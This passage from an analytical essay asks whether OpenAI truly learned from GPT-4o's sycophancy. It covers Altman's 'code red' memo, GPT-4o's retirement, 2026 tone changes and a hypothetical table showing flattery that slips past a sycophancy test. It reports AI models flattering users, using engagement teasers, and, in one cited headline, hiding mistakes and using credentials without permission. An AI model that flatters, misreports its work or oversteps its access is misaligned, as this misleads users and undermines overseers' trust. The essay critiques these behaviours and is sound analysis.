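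The target doesn't show that OpenAI planned to make ChatGPT more flattering. In the same month, the company updated ChatGPT to respond better to people in distress and wrote the new Model Spec section on real-world ties. A safer model can also fail to connect with people because it's slow or dull. But Turley treated the lost engagement as an emergency, when OpenAI could have accepted some of it as a result of correcting its April mistake.

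Altman declared a "code red" on 1 December. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reports that he called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT and told staff to delay other work, including AI agents and advertising. Google's Gemini 3 had recently overtaken OpenAI's models on LM Arena.

In the memo, Altman wrote that the top priority was to improve the models through "better use of user signals". For example, he said "we should be at the top of things like LM arena". OpenAI had used signals of this kind in its local user preference optimization, and they had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. The Journal reported that Altman thought the company had mitigated the worst aspects of the approach and could now enjoy its benefits. Someone who had worked on the model told the paper that the increase in daily users had been "a 'wow' bump". Altman also wanted more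 personalisation in ChatGPT.

Tangermann, in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats*, took the memo to mean that OpenAI was doubling down on user feedback even if this made its models more sycophantic. The evidence doesn't establish this, because "better use" could mean more careful use, such as filtering out votes that reward flattery. OpenAI told the Journal that its checks let it make ChatGPT warmer "without it becoming overly agreeable". According to Fortune (2025), Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, described the code red as a way to force focus and speed up model improvements.

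Even so, LM Arena is a strange example if Altman meant careful use. Its voters judge answers on the spot, so their votes are the kind of short-term feedback that OpenAI had blamed in April. Voters had also favoured agreeable answers by a wide margin when users made indefensible moral claims. Four months earlier, OpenAI had said it cared more about whether people did what they came to do, and Altman could have named a measure of that instead.

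The code red is therefore the strongest evidence that OpenAI's theory-in-use still included user approval as a measure of success. Altman wrote the memo for employees, who would act on it, when the company was worried about losing its lead. What a company prioritizes under such pressure is better evidence of its aims than what it publishes when the pressure is lower.

### GPT-4o's retirement and the evidence from 2026

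On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Some business and education customers kept it inside custom chatbots until 3 April, when OpenAI completed the retirement.

GPT-4o's fans protested its retirement again, but this time OpenAI did not back down. During a live podcast with Altman, a host said thousands of messages about GPT-4o were coming in. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that Altman did not directly address the retirement, but said relationships with chatbots were something "we got to worry about more".

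When OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement, it said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day and that newer models now offered what its fans had liked. It didn't cite sycophancy or safety as a reason, so the decision doesn't show that OpenAI had learned to put users' welfare ahead of their approval. Altman had said in August that usage would determine how long GPT-4o stayed, and by OpenAI's own account it did. Usage can also explain why OpenAI brought the model back.

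Quiroz-Gutierrez estimates that the 0.1 percent figure could mean about 100,000 people, based on 100 million daily users, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries put ChatGPT's daily audience in the hundreds of millions, which would make the number several times higher. OpenAI had also restored GPT-4o only for paying customers, so if the percentage counts free users, it understates how popular the model was among people who could choose it.

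OpenAI said that feedback from people who preferred GPT-4o's warmth "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the models that replaced it. These people were GPT-4o's most attached users, but their influence isn't necessarily bad, because a model can be warm without being sycophantic.

OpenAI's release notes from early 2026 show how it went on adjusting ChatGPT's manner:

| Date | Change to ChatGPT's everyday model |
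|---|---|
| 22 January | More conversational |
| 10 February | More measured and grounded |
| 3 March | Fewer caveats and dead ends, with changes that "directly" reflect user feedback |
| 16 March | Fewer teasers, such as "You'll never believe…" |

OpenAI seems to work rather like a thermostat, correcting the model when its tone is too stiff, too gushing or too cautious. The last change is the most interesting because teasers encourage people to keep chatting, so removing them could have reduced use. But OpenAI didn't say why it removed them. If users had complained that the teasers were annoying, the company was still following user feedback, which in this case happened to favour a less manipulative model.

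OpenAI says it limited user signals in training, but it hasn't published how much weight they now carry or how that has changed since April 2025. The 42 state attorneys general may learn more from their subpoena. According to Tech Times, they served it on 12 June 2026, four days after OpenAI filed confidentially to go public, and also asked for records on advertising.

OpenAI may be changing some of its commercial aims, though apparently not because of the flattery. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Altman admitted "missteps" in product direction and pretraining research when explaining how OpenAI had fallen behind its competitor Anthropic. In December, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that the company wanted employees to focus on short-term revenue instead of expanding the user base.

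That would be a change of aim, and it might ease the pressure to raise daily use. But Argyris and Schön described changes that correct an error, and nothing suggests that OpenAI moved towards revenue because of what happened in April 2025. The change also may not help much, because OpenAI sells subscriptions and people who feel attached to a chatbot are likely to keep paying for it.

International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Hid Mistakes And Used Credentials Without Permission* (2026) covers OpenAI's new process for investigating and disclosing incidents. This process will lead to double-loop learning only if investigators are allowed to conclude that a measure of success was part of the problem.

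### OpenAI's replies

OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement". It wants people to come back because ChatGPT helped them, and would regard use that harms them as a failure. On this account, the critics are attacking an aim the company doesn't have. The aim is sensible, but a count of daily users doesn't separate healthy engagement from harmful engagement. In August 2025, OpenAI said it held itself to one test, which was whether its staff would feel reassured if someone they loved turned to ChatGPT for support. That is a good question, but it would be hard to turn into a quarterly goal.

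OpenAI defends using the return rate as a measure by saying that people come back because ChatGPT is useful. That defence is more convincing for coding than for conversations where people confide in ChatGPT. OpenAI could keep counting returns as success for coding and stop doing so for those conversations, but it has not said that it does this.

The last reply is that adults should be able to choose the personality they want. Users can now pick styles such as "candid", "quirky" or "friendly", and OpenAI's announcement about GPT-4o appealed to "the principle of treating adults like adults". This argument has a lot of merit. People choose their friends and therapists, and it would be odd for a company to deny everyone a cheerful chatbot.

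But someone who picks "friendly" has chosen a tone, and hasn't asked ChatGPT to call a bad business plan good. OpenAI can respect that choice and still keep the substance of ChatGPT's answers the same, which its rule against sycophancy requires. So the appeal to adult choice justifies a warmer ChatGPT, but not training on user approval in ways that also change its judgments.

### Keeping an aim but limiting it

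The third premise of the case against OpenAI may be too strict. Suppose an airline wants its planes to leave on time, and has a near miss because a manager dismissed a mechanic's worry. The airline then lets any mechanic ground a plane without a manager's permission. It still wants punctual flights and measures them, but it has changed what happens when punctuality conflicts with safety. Most people would say it had learned something important.

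Argyris and Schön would probably agree. Their definition of double-loop learning in organisations includes resolving a conflict between norms by "setting new priorities and weightings of norms". So a company can keep an aim and still learn deeply if it ranks something above that aim or gives the aim less weight.

Under OpenAI's new approval rule, it seems the company still wants users to like its models but now lets bad behaviour outweigh their popularity. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* treats GPT-5's improvement over GPT-4o as evidence that companies' policy choices affect how their chatbots behave. OpenAI's new limits have probably made a difference to users, even though it kept its measures of success.

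Limits have a weakness, though. In a hypothetical example, OpenAI builds four versions of a model and wants the one that raises daily use the most, but its sycophancy test misses some kinds of flattery.

| Version | Replies with flattery the test detects | Replies with flattery the test misses | Change in daily users |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 0% | +1% |
| B | 5% | 0% | +3% |
| C | 12% | 0% | +6% |
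| D | 5% | 10% | +5% |

With no limit, OpenAI picks C, which flatters in 12 percent of replies. If it rejects any version that scores above 6 percent on its test, it picks D, which flatters in 15 percent. The limit works as intended, but the result is worse because OpenAI still picks whichever remaining version raises daily use most, and some of that increase comes from flattery the test can't detect. If D didn't exist, the limit would have led OpenAI to B, a clear improvement on C. A company that refused to count extra daily use as a success until it knew why people were coming back would have no reason to prefer D to A.

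So the middle position is right that a limit can count as deep learning by the company, but how much a limit protects users depends on how hard the company still pursues what it limits. OpenAI says it has reduced its pursuit of user approval by limiting user signals in training. Altman's memo suggests that this pursuit was increasing again by December 2025, and the public evidence since then doesn't settle which account is closer to the truth.

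There is little sign that OpenAI reconsidered its use of return rates. It defended them in August 2025, set a target for daily users in October and defended them again in November. On this measure, the evidence points to single-loop learning. The best evidence against that conclusion would be an update that increased daily use and passed the sycophancy test, but that OpenAI rejected because it didn't like the reasons people were coming back. There is no public record of such a case.
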